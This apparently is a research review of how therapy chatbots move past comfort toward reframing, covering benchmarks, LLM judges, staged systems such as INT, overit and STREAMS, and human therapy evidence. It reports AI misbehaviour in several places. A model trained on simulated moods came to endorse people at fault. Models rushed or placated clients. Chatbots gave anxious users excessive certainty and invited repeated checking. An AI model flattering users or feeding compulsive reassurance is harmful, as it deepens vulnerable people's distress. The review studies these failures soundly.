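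Lasting change should show up from one session to the next. *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 369 published case reports as courses of six to ten sessions, in which the counsellor works out what is wrong, intervenes, and then consolidates the gains. Its scoring tracks symptoms and strengths across sessions. So far, Pan and colleagues have used this scoring to show that their reconstructed cases are better than other datasets, but not to rank models over a whole course. The improvement in those cases is also partly built in, because GPT-5 wrote the conversations from reports whose outcomes were already known. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that highly resistant clients are under-represented.

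| Benchmark | Length of the test | Can it detect failure at later stages? |
|---|---|---|
| TrustMH-Bench, emotional support task | Single replies | No, the criteria reward a good reply at any stage |
| MindEval | A conversation | It can show that a session was weak, but the average doesn't say where |
| CARE-Bench | A conversation | Yes, mainly a failure to confront inconsistencies |
| PsychePass | 40–50 scripted turns | Yes, when one model does worse than another, but not when all do badly |
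| PsychEval | Six to ten sessions | Potentially the best, once researchers run models through full courses |

### When the judge has habits of its own

Whole sessions are too long for people to read in large numbers, so all these benchmarks use language models as judges. Chen and colleagues examined the errors of their judge, DeepSeek-R1. It compared every pair of sessions in both orders, so each position should have won equally often. Instead, one position won 56.8% of the time and the other 37.5%. The researchers then split the sessions into phases and alternated which model came first, which brought the figures to 47.4% and 46.0%. A benchmark that skipped this step could rank two similar models largely by the order in which the judge received their sessions.

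The judge was also least reliable when comparing two strong models, which is where a developer would most need it. Two experienced counsellors checked 30 cases. The judge agreed with them almost perfectly when a strong model faced a weak one, but its agreement score fell to about 0.57 when both models were strong. The counsellors still agreed with each other at 0.85 in those cases, because they could see differences between good sessions that the judge missed.

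Using one model in several roles causes other faults. In the resistant-client study, DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote the client's lines, judged the sessions and competed as a counsellor. It didn't win, so crude favouritism isn't the problem. But if it tends to portray reluctant clients as softening after a clear explanation of cognitive therapy, it will write the client that way and then, as judge, rate the result as convincing. A different model used as judge might rate it lower.

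These habits matter more once developers train models on the scores. Chen and colleagues used their tournament results to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which improved on nine of the 12 skills, including empathy, but got worse at handling crises, making suggestions and respecting ethical limits. They regard the decline in suggestions as acceptable for therapy, but the decline in crisis handling is harder to accept.

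### Rewarding warmth, or expecting too much too soon

An evaluation that rewards warmth can miss whether a chatbot helps someone change. A model could tell Ruth that she sounds worn out, that her feelings make sense and that she deserves better, and score very well on empathy and helpfulness without changing her belief that she doesn't matter to anyone. Similarly, when training on simulated users' moods made a model endorse more people who were at fault, a standard measure of emotional validation did not help detect this change.

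An evaluation can also create the gap by scoring replies on the later stages before those stages are due. If a judge scores the first reply to Ruth's message for "reconnecting", the model loses marks for not asking about Mrs Hale, whom Ruth hasn't mentioned. The 2025 experiment may be a milder case, since some of the low ratings for the later stages could reflect a model that moved at a sensible pace and ran out of time.

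Pushing models to score better on such a test could do harm. The psychologists who reviewed CARE-Bench's worst sessions found that models rushed clients as well as placating them. Some hesitant clients felt that nothing would help, and the models pressed tasks on them too early, which eroded trust. Extra marks for change would encourage more of this. Rewarding patience instead would be no better, because models also avoided confrontation on the same benchmark.

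The coding manual that Baldo and colleagues used takes the timing of each move into account. It places acknowledgement before interpretation, challenge or planning, and warns against normalising a feeling when that would "prematurely reassure" the client. A benchmark could also take timing into account when scoring sessions. Once Ruth has mentioned the hospital, the judge would check whether the model asks about it in the next few turns. Before that, the judge would count any confident explanation of her character as a mistake. The simulated Ruth shouldn't have an answer ready for every good question.

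## Systems built to move a conversation through the stages

A benchmark that checked whether a model asks about Ruth's hospital visit would show which models fail to ask, but not why. A model may be unable to ask a good re-authoring question, or it may be able to but never do so because it isn't told when. Researchers can investigate this by adding outside guidance, such as a planner, a set of examples or a progress check, without changing the model's weights.

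Several groups have built systems that move a conversation through the stages. Their results suggest that guiding the model helps, but that telling it which stage it has reached does surprisingly little by itself. Showing it how experts handle that stage, or having it choose a type of reply before writing, seems to help more.

### How INT writes one reply

INT, which Feng and colleagues built on GPT-4o, goes through four steps for every reply. Suppose Ruth has just mentioned her six hours at the hospital.

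1. **Choose a stage.** GPT-4o reads the conversation for signs of trust, signs that the client sees the problem as part of herself, hints of a different story, and mentions of relationships. The hospital visit doesn't fit Ruth's story that she is forgettable, so the planner should choose re-authoring.
2. **Choose a reflection level.** Each stage has several levels of depth. The choice depends on how the client is telling her story, how ready she seems and which levels the system has already used. With Ruth, it might ask what happened that day before asking what it says about her.
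3. **Retrieve five expert examples.** The system converts Ruth's message, the stage and the level into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It then searches a library of expert replies for the five with the most similar numbers.
4. **Write the reply.** GPT-4o receives the conversation, the stage, the level and the five examples, and writes something in the same style.

### What each step added

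Feng and colleagues tested two reduced versions of INT. One chose only a stage, and the other chose a stage and a level but had no expert examples. The table gives the ratings from human participants and the share of each conversation taken up by innovative moments.

| Version | Reassuring | Transformative | Reconnecting | Innovative moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o playing a therapist | 3.11 | 2.52 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
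| Chooses a stage | 3.16 | 2.65 | 2.63 | 22.5% |
| Chooses a stage and a level | 3.13 | 2.74 | 2.69 | 27.0% |
| Also retrieves expert examples (full INT) | 3.09 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 29.7% |

INT scored 0.90 points higher than plain GPT-4o on the transformative dimension. About three-quarters of that gain, 0.68 points, came with the expert examples, and the proportion is almost the same for reconnecting. The two planning steps together added the other 0.22 points. With 20 people per group, a difference that small could easily be chance, while 0.68 is just outside the widest plausible margin of error.

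What people said in the conversations supports planning more strongly. About two-thirds of the rise in innovative moments appeared with planning alone, before examples were added. For Level 2 moments, in which clients talk about change in themselves, the share of the conversation rose from 10.8% with plain GPT-4o to 14.0% with stage planning, 14.5% with both kinds of planning and 19.4% with the full system, so planning supplied a bit over 40% of the gain. However, these shares also rise when the therapist writes less.

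Feng and colleagues added the parts in a fixed order and didn't test examples without planning, so their results don't show that developers could drop the planner and keep the examples. The planner's choices also determine which examples the system retrieves. If the planner put Ruth in the wrong stage, the system would probably retrieve five good answers that didn't fit her situation.

GPT-4o probably lacked examples to follow more than it lacked a plan. A trainee told to "do some re-authoring" may know the definition and still not know what to ask, and five questions from an experienced therapist would help more. If so, the examples supply some skill as well as direction, and it is too simple to blame either inability or missing instructions alone. The examples may also steer the model towards the kinds of questions that score well on Feng and colleagues' questionnaire.

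INT did not rush every conversation to the last stage. In the follow-up study, where 30 people discussed the same personal topic with each version, re-authoring took up 20.1% of the conversation with INT and re-membering took up 14.9%. Externalization took up about 40% with every version.

Feng and colleagues also tried to teach INT's structure to a smaller model. They had INT talk to simulated clients based on Liu and colleagues' emotional support dataset, and trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting conversations. They trained a second copy on the original human conversations. Three experts then compared the two models on 50 test dialogues from each source. The INT-trained model had a large advantage only on the INT-style dialogues, which resembled its training data. The experts preferred it on those by 32 to 8, with 10 ties. On the original dialogues, they preferred it by 20 to 16, with 14 ties,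 and judged the other model's suggestions slightly better.

### Making the model choose before it writes

INT selects the stage and the depth before GPT-4o writes to the client. Baldo and colleagues used a lighter kind of direction, in which the model chooses for itself but has to make the choice explicit. They turned their ten therapeutic moves into tools, which are normally functions that a model can call while it works, such as a web search. Here, calling a tool commits the model to a kind of reply, such as a challenge or a reflection. The model had to call at least one before each turn.

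The researchers measured how far each model's use of the moves differed from that of human therapists. The average difference was 7.8 percentage points without help and 4.2 with the tools, one of which the model had to call in order to reply. Putting the same list of moves and descriptions in the system prompt, where a model could ignore it, only reduced the difference to 7.3.

The effect varied widely between models. GPT 5.6 Terra's average difference fell from 9.3 points to 2.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 9.5 to 7.5.

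The individual moves suggest that matching human therapists more closely does not mean progress towards the later stages. The figures are percentages of therapist turns, averaged over the three models.

| Move | Human therapists | Continuing a human session: without → with tools | Leading a session: without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4 | 64.4 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 43.2 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 → 36.4 | 44.8 → 49.4 |
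| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 → 4.3 | 14.3 → 14.3 |
| Challenge | 4.0 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 4.0 |
| Action planning | 4.3 | 4.9 → 3.6 | 6.7 → 7.1 |
| Skill building | 8.3 | 7.6 → 7.9 | 0.3 → 1.9 |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4 | 0.8 → 1.1 | 2.3 → 4.0 |

When the models continued human sessions, more than 90% of the improvement in these averages came from inquiry and shared understanding, as the models asked fewer questions and did more reflecting and validating. So the tools made the models more like therapists largely by making them more comforting. The human figure they moved towards also probably includes a lot of spoken "okays". Interpretation rose to about the human level, but challenge didn't change.

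The tools also narrowed the difference from human therapists much less when the models led. By a rough calculation from the averages, it fell from 5.8 points to 4.8, compared with a fall from 8.3 to 4.5 when the models continued a human session. Skill building increased sixfold but still made up only 1.9% of turns, so models evidently still seldom start an exercise when given the option.

Baldo and colleagues also checked whether the models chose the same move as the therapist at each turn. They sampled four replies per turn and counted a success if any of them matched a move that most of the psychologists had labelled. The tools raised the success rate from 55% to 63%. When a label from any one psychologist was enough, the rate rose from 66% to 73%. Allowing four attempts is generous, since a client gets only one reply, but a move that differs from the therapist's may be just as good.

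In *Steering the Compass*, Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit when models picked one of eight cognitive-behavioural strategies and received its definition before writing a reply. This brought replies closer to a reference counsellor's in every model tested, including six with no extra training, and worked better than having the models revise their own drafts. However, resemblance to a reference is only a crude measure of quality.

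### A chatbot that must find the belief first

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) built *overit*, a chatbot that takes someone through a single conversation of about 20 minutes. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, they tested it in a randomized trial and, unlike the experiments above, followed up with participants after the conversation.

The conversation has four phases. The chatbot first gathers the story of the breakup. It then looks for a limiting belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and examines the evidence for it. Next it asks "what if" questions to bring out other interpretations, and finally it helps the person put into words what has changed. This is cognitive reappraisal, and the order of the phases also draws on memory reconsolidation, the theory that recalling an emotional memory briefly opens it to revision if the person then experiences something that contradicts it.

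Menzel and colleagues suspected that a model told in one prompt to both validate and challenge would mostly validate, so they gave it only the instructions for the current phase. Feng and colleagues' 2025 prompt instead listed all four therapeutic stages, along with a rule about simple comfort.

For every turn, *overit* makes two separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One writes the reply. The other never talks to the user and checks the last three exchanges against five yes-or-no milestones:

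- The person has expressed a core limiting belief.
- The conversation has challenged that belief.
- The person has seriously considered another interpretation.
- The person has put a new insight or change of view into words.
- The conversation has reached a natural close.

The phase depends mostly on the number of turns, which is capped at 18. The only milestone that can delay a phase change is identifying a core belief, which the chatbot must do before it leaves the second phase.

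Using separate calls is a sensible way to counter the tendency to comfort, but the trial didn't compare it with a single long prompt, so we don't know how much the separate calls contributed.

### The breakup trial

The trial included 254 adults in the United States and Britain, recruited online. Researchers randomly assigned 121 to the chatbot and 133 to a control group that only answered questionnaires. Participants had broken up almost 18 months earlier on average, and nearly a third were in a new relationship.

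| Follow-up | Fall in distress, chatbot group | Fall in distress, control group | Standardised difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points | −0.70 |
| About 1 month | 9.8 points | 7.3 points | −0.26 |

Both groups started at about 35 to 36 points on the Breakup Distress Scale. The standardised difference is the gap between the groups divided by how much individual scores varied, and a minus sign means the chatbot group improved more. These figures come from people who completed the relevant follow-up.

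A difference of 0.70 after one conversation is large, about twice the average that Menzel and colleagues cite for phone-based programmes that include reappraisal. However, those programmes dealt with other problems, such as depression.

By one month, the gap had more than halved because the control group was catching up, although the chatbot group had improved slightly further. The conversation may therefore have sped up a recovery that was coming anyway, which would still be worthwhile. The one-month result is also less certain. The researchers' full statistical model found a significant advantage for the chatbot group, but in a simple comparison, the difference between the two averages was slightly smaller than its margin of error of about 2.9 points. The researchers added this follow-up after planning the trial and sent it only to people who had finished the first day's survey.

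Almost a third of participants (32.7%) didn't complete the seven-day follow-up, including 42 of the 121 in the chatbot group. If those 42 improved only as much as the average control participant, the difference between the groups would shrink from about 5.6 points to 3.6. If they didn't improve at all, it would be about 2.3. Attrition could have inflated the result considerably, but the effect would disappear only under a more pessimistic assumption, such as many of them getting worse.

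The bigger problem is that the control group had no chat. People in the treatment group spent 20 minutes telling their story to a chatbot that replied warmly, used their former partner's name and asked them to think. Any of that might have helped even if the chatbot had challenged none of their beliefs. The app also showed them their distress as a "breakup recovery score", which the controls didn't see. The trial shows that *overit* worked better than filling in forms, but it can't show that reframing worked better than comfort or attention.

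Some of the evidence points towards reframing. People in the chatbot group were 44 percentage points more likely than controls to report a sudden insight straight after the session, and those who reported one tended to improve more. Statistically, insight accounted for about a third of the effect. One participant wrote that the chatbot had connected their loneliness to "the wall that I had put up". But someone who already feels better may be more willing to call a thought an insight, and the controls had just filled in a survey, which offered little to prompt one.

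On average, users didn't find the chatbot cold for challenging them, and they rated it 6.26 for empathy and support. The control group gave its version of the app 4.78 even though that version never talked to them, which suggests that such ratings are an imprecise measure of empathy. In their comments, some users found the chatbot's directness about their beliefs uncomfortable, while others valued it. Users also complained about its pace, its long replies and its habit of asking several questions at once.

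Menzel and colleagues say the next trial should compare *overit* with a chatbot that offers empathy but doesn't follow the four-phase sequence. If the two did equally well, the sequence would add little beyond getting people to talk.

### Giving the pacing to a second model

A developer could also have a second model decide when to move to the next stage. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session of cognitive-behavioural therapy with a chatbot built this way.

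Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes 30-minute chatbot sessions with students who had problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations. A background model tracked the time and the conversation, and steered the chatbot from building a connection to working out the problem, then to an intervention, and then to a polite ending.

Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where 40 points out of 66 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot reached that threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies.

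The therapists' overall lead over the chatbot (d = −0.30) depends on which studies are included. The chatbot scored about the same as therapists in the six most rigorous studies (d = −0.08) and better than them in five studies of medium quality (d = 0.52). The overall lead must therefore come mainly from the weakest studies, so it is weak evidence. The raters also knew they were scoring a chatbot.

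According to Dolan, the chatbot beat human therapists at general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but it struggled to identify key beliefs, help people discover things for themselves and adapt its methods to the person. This is close to the 2025 gap between reassurance and the later stages, and it remained even though the system reliably moved the session along. A chatbot can therefore reach the intervention on time without having found the right thing to work on.

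The study didn't test the chatbot without the background model, so it can't show whether pacing improved the chatbot. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, did compare a directed system with plain models. They work with Limbic, a company that makes AI for mental health care, and their system adds a layer of clinical reasoning to a language model. It scored 43% higher for therapeutic competence than any of the general-purpose models, and higher than licensed therapists. Added direction can evidently produce much better scores than the Aarhus chatbot's, but a competence score rates the therapist's performance and doesn't measure client outcomes.

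### Training the part that chooses

Choosing a strategy can also be trained separately from writing the reply. STREAMS, the counselling system in *When Clients Stop Following*, has a Thinker that picks one of 15 strategies and a Presenter that turns it into a reply. Some strategies, such as setting an agenda or reviewing homework, organise the session. Others, such as clarifying, reassuring, redirecting or confronting, deal with reluctant clients.

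Unlike the planner in INT, the Thinker is trained. It first learned from 2,000 conversations that GPT-5.4 had written, and then from reinforcement learning with simulated clients who resisted. Its reward had two parts:

reward = improvement in the client's emotion + progress through the session's stages

The emotional part of the reward alone would resemble RLVER's reward and could favour comfort for the same reasons. The stage part discourages this, because a Thinker that only soothed the client would never earn the reward for moving forward. The Thinker also loses points for steps that don't belong to the current stage.

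Two versions of STREAMS use GPT-5.4 with no extra training to write the replies, and differ only in the Thinker, which makes choices that guide those replies. Four cognitive therapy practitioners rated conversations with resistant clients out of 5. For helping clients make progress after resisting, GPT-5.4 scored 3.45 with a Thinker that had learned only from examples and 4.05 with one that had also been through reinforcement learning. The improvement is decent evidence that a lack of direction was part of GPT-5.4's problem.

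However, the practitioners didn't rate GPT-5.4 without a Thinker, so it's possible the model would do as well alone. The automated judge, which the researchers distrust, scored it slightly higher alone (9.33) than with the better Thinker (8.94). One of the rival counselling models, which had no Thinker, also scored 4.01 for progress.

In testing, the simulator gives the Thinker in STREAMS information about what the client is feeling. STREAMS wouldn't have this advantage with Ruth, who might type "fine" regardless of how she felt.

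### Moving on too soon

All these systems have to decide when a person is ready for the next step, and they fail in different ways.

| System | What decides the next step | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| INT | GPT-4o, reading the conversation before each reply | It may judge readiness wrongly, and planning did little without expert examples |
| Moves as tools | The model, choosing a move each turn | It plans only one turn ahead and rarely starts an exercise |
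| *overit* | Mostly the number of turns | It can reach the closing phase before anything has changed |
| The Aarhus chatbot | A second model that tracks time and context | It moves through the session without reliably finding the key belief |
| STREAMS | A trained Thinker | It can follow its strategy too rigidly |

Counting turns is the crudest way to move a conversation through the stages. If Ruth needed twelve turns to describe what happened with her sister, a system like *overit* would have six left for everything else. Its one required milestone ensures that it has a belief to work on, but it doesn't have to wait until Ruth has seriously considered another interpretation. It could ask her what feels different now even if nothing does, and a polite person will usually come up with an answer.

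Under the instructions for the second phase, the model "MUST identify at least one core limiting belief". This compulsory milestone also creates a risk that someone who is sad about a breakup, but has drawn no harsh conclusion from it, might be questioned repeatedly until they produce one.

Unlike a turn counter, a planner that reads the conversation can respond to the person and return to an earlier stage. Wang and colleagues criticise scripted counselling systems for lacking this flexibility. But reading the conversation doesn't guarantee good timing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that INT may not fully capture the balance between strategies, and that externalizing or re-authoring at the wrong moment may impede progress.

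Reinforcement learning can make a planner less flexible again. The version of STREAMS in which both the writer and the Thinker are trained scored 4.23 for choosing effective strategies against resistance but only 3.51 for progress. Its researchers suggest that rigid execution may be the reason. A penalty for leaving the current stage would encourage rigidity, since the counsellor needs to leave that stage when a client suddenly returns to something painful.

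The tools didn't stop the models from rushing either. Models that led their own sessions still planned actions more often than human therapists did. In one session that Baldo and colleagues use as an example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to concrete steps six times between 38% and 88% of the way through. It suggested a pause before submitting anything, then set times for checking a portal, then asked what it would take to tell someone that week, and later who could be on standby for a phone call. Each suggestion was reasonable, but a client might have wanted to stop and talk about the call.

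A therapist who is unsure about the pace can ask the client, which Baldo and colleagues call process alignment. Their manual gives the example, "I think I moved too quickly there. How did that land for you?" Models that led a session rarely did this, and the tools raised its share to only 1.3% of turns, though psychologists often disagreed about which turns counted. But a system could be told to ask Ruth whether she wants to stay with the subject before it changes stage. Her answer would be better evidence of whether to move on than a turn count.

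## Whether comfort alone is enough for recovery

Designers who build chatbots to move past comfort assume that doing so helps people recover better. Psychologists have tested that assumption more directly with human listeners than anyone has with chatbots. The evidence supports it fairly well for a single upsetting experience, but much less well for the treatment of depression.

### A friend to talk to after an upsetting film

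Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, showed 89 young adults nine and a half minutes of film about child prostitution, cruelty to livestock and Nazi concentration camps. Each participant had come with a friend, partner or sibling who studied psychology. While the film ran, the researchers gave this companion written instructions for a five- to ten-minute conversation.

Half the companions had to be warm, by listening, sympathising and showing that they understood, while the other half had to stay emotionally neutral. Within each half, some companions also offered a positive reframing, telling the participant that the feelings were normal but that footage like this had led to tougher laws on sex tourism, the closure of the livestock markets and the Nuremberg trials. The rest gave no opinion. Two days later, the participants watched the film again.

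| Companion's manner | Upset after talking (1–10) | Upset after second viewing (1–10) | Closeness after talking (1–7) | Benefit of the talk, rated two days later (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Warm, no reframing | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Neutral, with reframing | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Neutral, no reframing | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

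Reframing reduced distress both times. After the second viewing, distress averaged 5.70 among people who had heard the reframing and 7.08 among the others, a difference of 1.4 points with a margin of error of about one point. Those who had heard it also had a better opinion of human nature. Warmth didn't reduce distress. Just after the conversation, people with warm companions were slightly more upset than people with neutral ones, and two days later there was no reliable difference.

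Warmth made people feel closer to their companion and less lonely, but both effects had faded two days later. People also tended to rate the warm conversations as more beneficial, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The rating covered whether the conversation had given them a new perspective and reduced their negative feelings, and warmth had done neither. If people judge chatbots the same way, some will credit a comforting model with benefits it did not provide.

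An earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues (2004), which Nils and Rimé describe, supports the same conclusion. People who talked about an upsetting film with someone who challenged their view of it recovered better than people who didn't talk, but people who talked to someone supportive recovered no better than those who didn't talk.

But the reframing in Nils and Rimé's experiment included the good news that the markets had closed. A friend comforting Ruth, the bookkeeper whose sister ignored her birthday, has no such facts to offer. The participants were also reacting to other people's suffering, and each of the four groups had only about 20 participants. The neutral companions were friends told to act detached, so their coldness may explain the difference in closeness as much as the other companions' warmth does. Nobody rated their distress before the conversation, so the warm talks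 may have upset people further or just soothed them less.

Nils and Rimé suggest offering comfort soon after a bad experience, when people rarely want to change their minds, and reframing later. That fits the usual order of therapy, but they didn't test this timing. In their experiment, reframing worked within minutes of the film, though it might not work so soon after a real loss.

Friends of the warm companions who also reframed were about a point less upset than friends of those who only comforted, and felt about as close to their companions, so a chatbot doesn't have to give up warmth to reframe.

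### Supportive therapy for depression

Non-directive supportive therapy is the closest thing to a test of comfort alone as a treatment for depression. The therapist listens, reflects feelings and helps people put their experiences into words, but doesn't teach techniques or steer them towards a particular interpretation.

*The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 31 studies. Supportive therapy beat control conditions, such as a waiting list, by 0.58 standard deviations, a considerable effect. Other therapies beat supportive therapy by 0.20 standard deviations, which means the average person in another therapy does better than about 58% of the people in supportive therapy. If there were no difference, that figure would be 50%.

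Even this lead disappeared when the researchers accounted for allegiance, which is when the people running a trial favour one of its therapies. This needn't involve dishonesty. A team that has spent years developing a cognitive treatment will probably deliver it with care, and may put less thought into the comparison therapy. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas at some cost to objectivity.

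A larger meta-analysis, *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024), covers 48 trials with 5,075 participants and has similar overall results. Supportive therapy beat control groups by 0.53 and trailed other therapies by 0.21. The gap with other therapies was larger in trials that used supportive therapy as the control group. In the 14 comparisons that didn't, it was only 0.05, which is compatible with no difference. The researchers suspect that some trials included supportive therapy as an "intent-to-fail" treatment.

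The correction for allegiance is open to dispute, because researchers might favour a therapy after seeing that it works better. The 2025 analysis of allegiance also covered humanistic therapies, the wider family that includes supportive therapy, and found that allegiance made a significant difference in only two of five outcome comparisons. On balance, techniques beyond support probably add a small benefit for the average depressed person, but they may add none.

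But a chatbot that sends kind messages is not equivalent to a supportive therapist, who gives someone regular, undivided attention and plenty of room to think aloud. Ruth could describe her six hours at the hospital to a therapist who only reflected her words and still arrive at "someone who stays" by herself. These trials therefore compare ways of helping people, and some people in supportive therapy will have changed how they see their problem without prompting.

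### What the relationship may contribute

Many psychologists would have predicted such a small difference. In 1936, Saul Rosenzweig proposed that therapies get similar results because they share helpful ingredients. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) reviews this common-factors position and identifies Bruce Wampold's version as the best developed.

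In Wampold's model, client and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then helps in three ways. The first is the relationship itself, since contact with a caring person may be healing, especially for people with few good relationships. The second is hope, which people gain from an explanation of their problem and a plan for dealing with it. The third is the specific tasks of each therapy, such as testing a belief or repairing a friendship. Wampold thinks these tasks help by getting people to do healthy things, and that the theory behind them matters less.

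Comfort therefore belongs mainly to one of Wampold's routes. A chatbot that only reassured Ruth would offer her something like the relationship, but it wouldn't explain why she keeps counting phone calls or give her anything to try. Someone can fully accept the common-factors position and still think comfort isn't enough.

The 2012 meta-analysis included an estimate of how much each ingredient contributes. The researchers credited 33.3% of improvement to factors outside therapy, 49.6% to what supportive therapy adds, and 17.1% to what other therapies add beyond that. The last two shares match the effect sizes above, and together they imply that people in the control groups improved by about 0.39 standard deviations:

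0.39 + 0.58 + 0.20 = 1.17

0.20 ÷ 1.17 = 17.1%

The share of improvement attributed to specific techniques depends heavily on the 0.20 difference. If the true difference were 0.05, as in the 14 fairer comparisons, that share would be about 5%. In their later review, Cuijpers and colleagues advise great caution about the percentages, because researcher allegiance strongly affected the comparison and most of the studies had a considerable risk of bias.

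Supporters of the common-factors position also point to the therapeutic alliance. *Psychotherapy Works* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies in which the alliance explained about 8% of the variation in how well clients did. This link is modest, and it doesn't reflect warmth alone, because the alliance includes agreement on aims and tasks. Clients may also grow fonder of their therapist because they are getting better. Some newer studies track the alliance and clients' progress over time and find that the alliance improves first, but something else, such as a new job, could still cause both changes. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that researchers don't yet know whether therapies work through common factors, specific ones or both.

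Comfort and curiosity may also have similar effects within a session. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,573 sessions with 37 clients. Clients disclosed slightly more after a therapist showed empathy or explored what they had said, and the two links were equally strong. Rapport in the previous session made no detectable difference.

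### When reassurance keeps a worry going

In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and health anxiety, comfort can contribute to the problem. Wang's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, sets out the reassurance-seeking cycle that clinical researchers describe.

Tom, a hypothetical 24-year-old, notices one evening that his eyelid is twitching. He has read that twitching can be a sign of motor neurone disease, and he can't stop thinking about it. He asks his girlfriend, who says everyone gets twitches when they're tired. He feels better for about an hour. Then he realises he didn't mention the twitch he had in his calf last week, so her answer might not count. He feels as frightened as before and asks her again.

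Nothing she said was wrong, but Tom now feels safe because she answered. He doesn't learn that he would have been fine without asking, or that he already knew enough to put the worry aside. Reassurance also tends to wear off faster with repetition, so he needs more of it for the same relief. His real difficulty is that he can't tolerate even a little doubt, and no answer can remove all of it. A therapist would usually help him leave the question unanswered until the urge to ask faded.

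People seek reassurance about more than illness. A scale clinicians use to measure reassurance-seeking also covers fear of having made the wrong decision and fear of being unloved or a bad person. If Ruth asked every night whether she was a burden, "of course not" could affect her in the same way. A single kind answer on the evening of her birthday would be harmless. The risk comes from repetition, so it is hard to see in any one reply.

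### Chatbots that always answer

A partner who is repeatedly asked for the same reassurance may eventually say that they've been over this, but a chatbot can keep providing it at any hour. Golden and Aboujaoude argued in 2026 that general-purpose chatbots can perpetuate OCD and anxiety disorders by feeding reassurance-seeking, avoidance and the need to know. In *Reassurance Robots* (2026), Barkhuff studied an online OCD community whose members described chatbots becoming part of their compulsive routines.

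Wang collected Reddit posts in which people sought reassurance and sent 360 of them to four models with a minimal system prompt. GPT-5.4 then labelled the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained each behaviour.

| What the reply did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave more certainty than the case allowed | 82 | 68 | 98 | 96 |
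| Told the person what to conclude or do | 78 | 61 | 99 | 93 |
| Kept the analysis going | 91 | 69 | 3 | 1 |
| Pointed out the reassurance-seeking | 20 | 38 | 19 | 23 |
| Turned to coping with the anxiety | 51 | 29 | 56 | 52 |

GPT-5.4 told a 21-year-old who was terrified of ALS, a form of motor neurone disease, that reassurance helps for a moment before health anxiety "comes back and asks for more". It ended the same reply by offering to go through the symptoms and help decide whether they fitted anxiety better than ALS. This suggests a model can describe the reassurance cycle correctly and still invite the user back into it.

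The percentages are probably too high. When judging that same reply, GPT-5.4 counted the statement that worrying about ALS can't cause it as excessive certainty, even though the statement is true. Three people checked the selection of posts and agreed well with the model, but nobody checked its labels for the replies. GPT-5.4 also judged its own replies along with the other models'. The differences between models are more convincing, especially the gap between the two that usually continued the analysis and the two that almost never did.

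Those offers to continue complicate the case for asking more questions. Most studies of chatbot support would count "Tell me more about what you noticed" as exploration, and a narrative therapist might ask it, but it invites Tom to start another round of checking. Reframing can go wrong in the same way, since someone with health anxiety can collect alternative explanations for a twitch as eagerly as comforting words. It would help Tom to move the conversation from whether he is ill to what happens each time he asks. A model can do that only if it detects that he has asked before, perhaps in a different conversation.

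None of this work shows how often chatbots worsen anxiety. Golden and Aboujaoude proposed a mechanism, Barkhuff relied on users' accounts, and Wang tested single replies. It would be far more informative to follow anxious people for several weeks and have half of them use a chatbot that declines to answer the same worry twice.

### Do innovative moments lead to recovery?

If the later stages help people, clients who talk more about change should recover better. The evidence from innovative moments tends to support this but is limited. Three small studies in Gonçalves and colleagues' review support it, and Drüge and colleagues found a weak link between talk of change in one session and fewer symptoms at the next.

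Cuijpers and colleagues list the evidence needed to show that something in therapy causes recovery. The supposed cause must change before the symptoms do, more of it should bring more improvement, and researchers must rule out other causes. They also need a plausible theory and experiments that change the supposed cause directly. Drüge and colleagues' session-to-session result meets the first requirement in part. But a patient who has had a good week may talk about change because she already feels better, and go on improving for the same reason.

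In Feng and colleagues' experiment, people randomly assigned to INT talked more about change than those assigned to GPT-4o. The experiment didn't measure distress, however, so nobody knows whether this helped them. The same design could test that if participants also completed a depression questionnaire before the conversation and again a month later.

### Chatbots that reduced symptoms

Therapy chatbots can help people, at least compared with waiting. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapist-patient dialogues written by experts. They assigned 106 adults to use it for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

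| Average fall in symptom score | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 |
| Depression, 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Anxiety, 4 weeks | 2.32 | 0.13 |
| Anxiety, 8 weeks | 3.18 | 1.11 |

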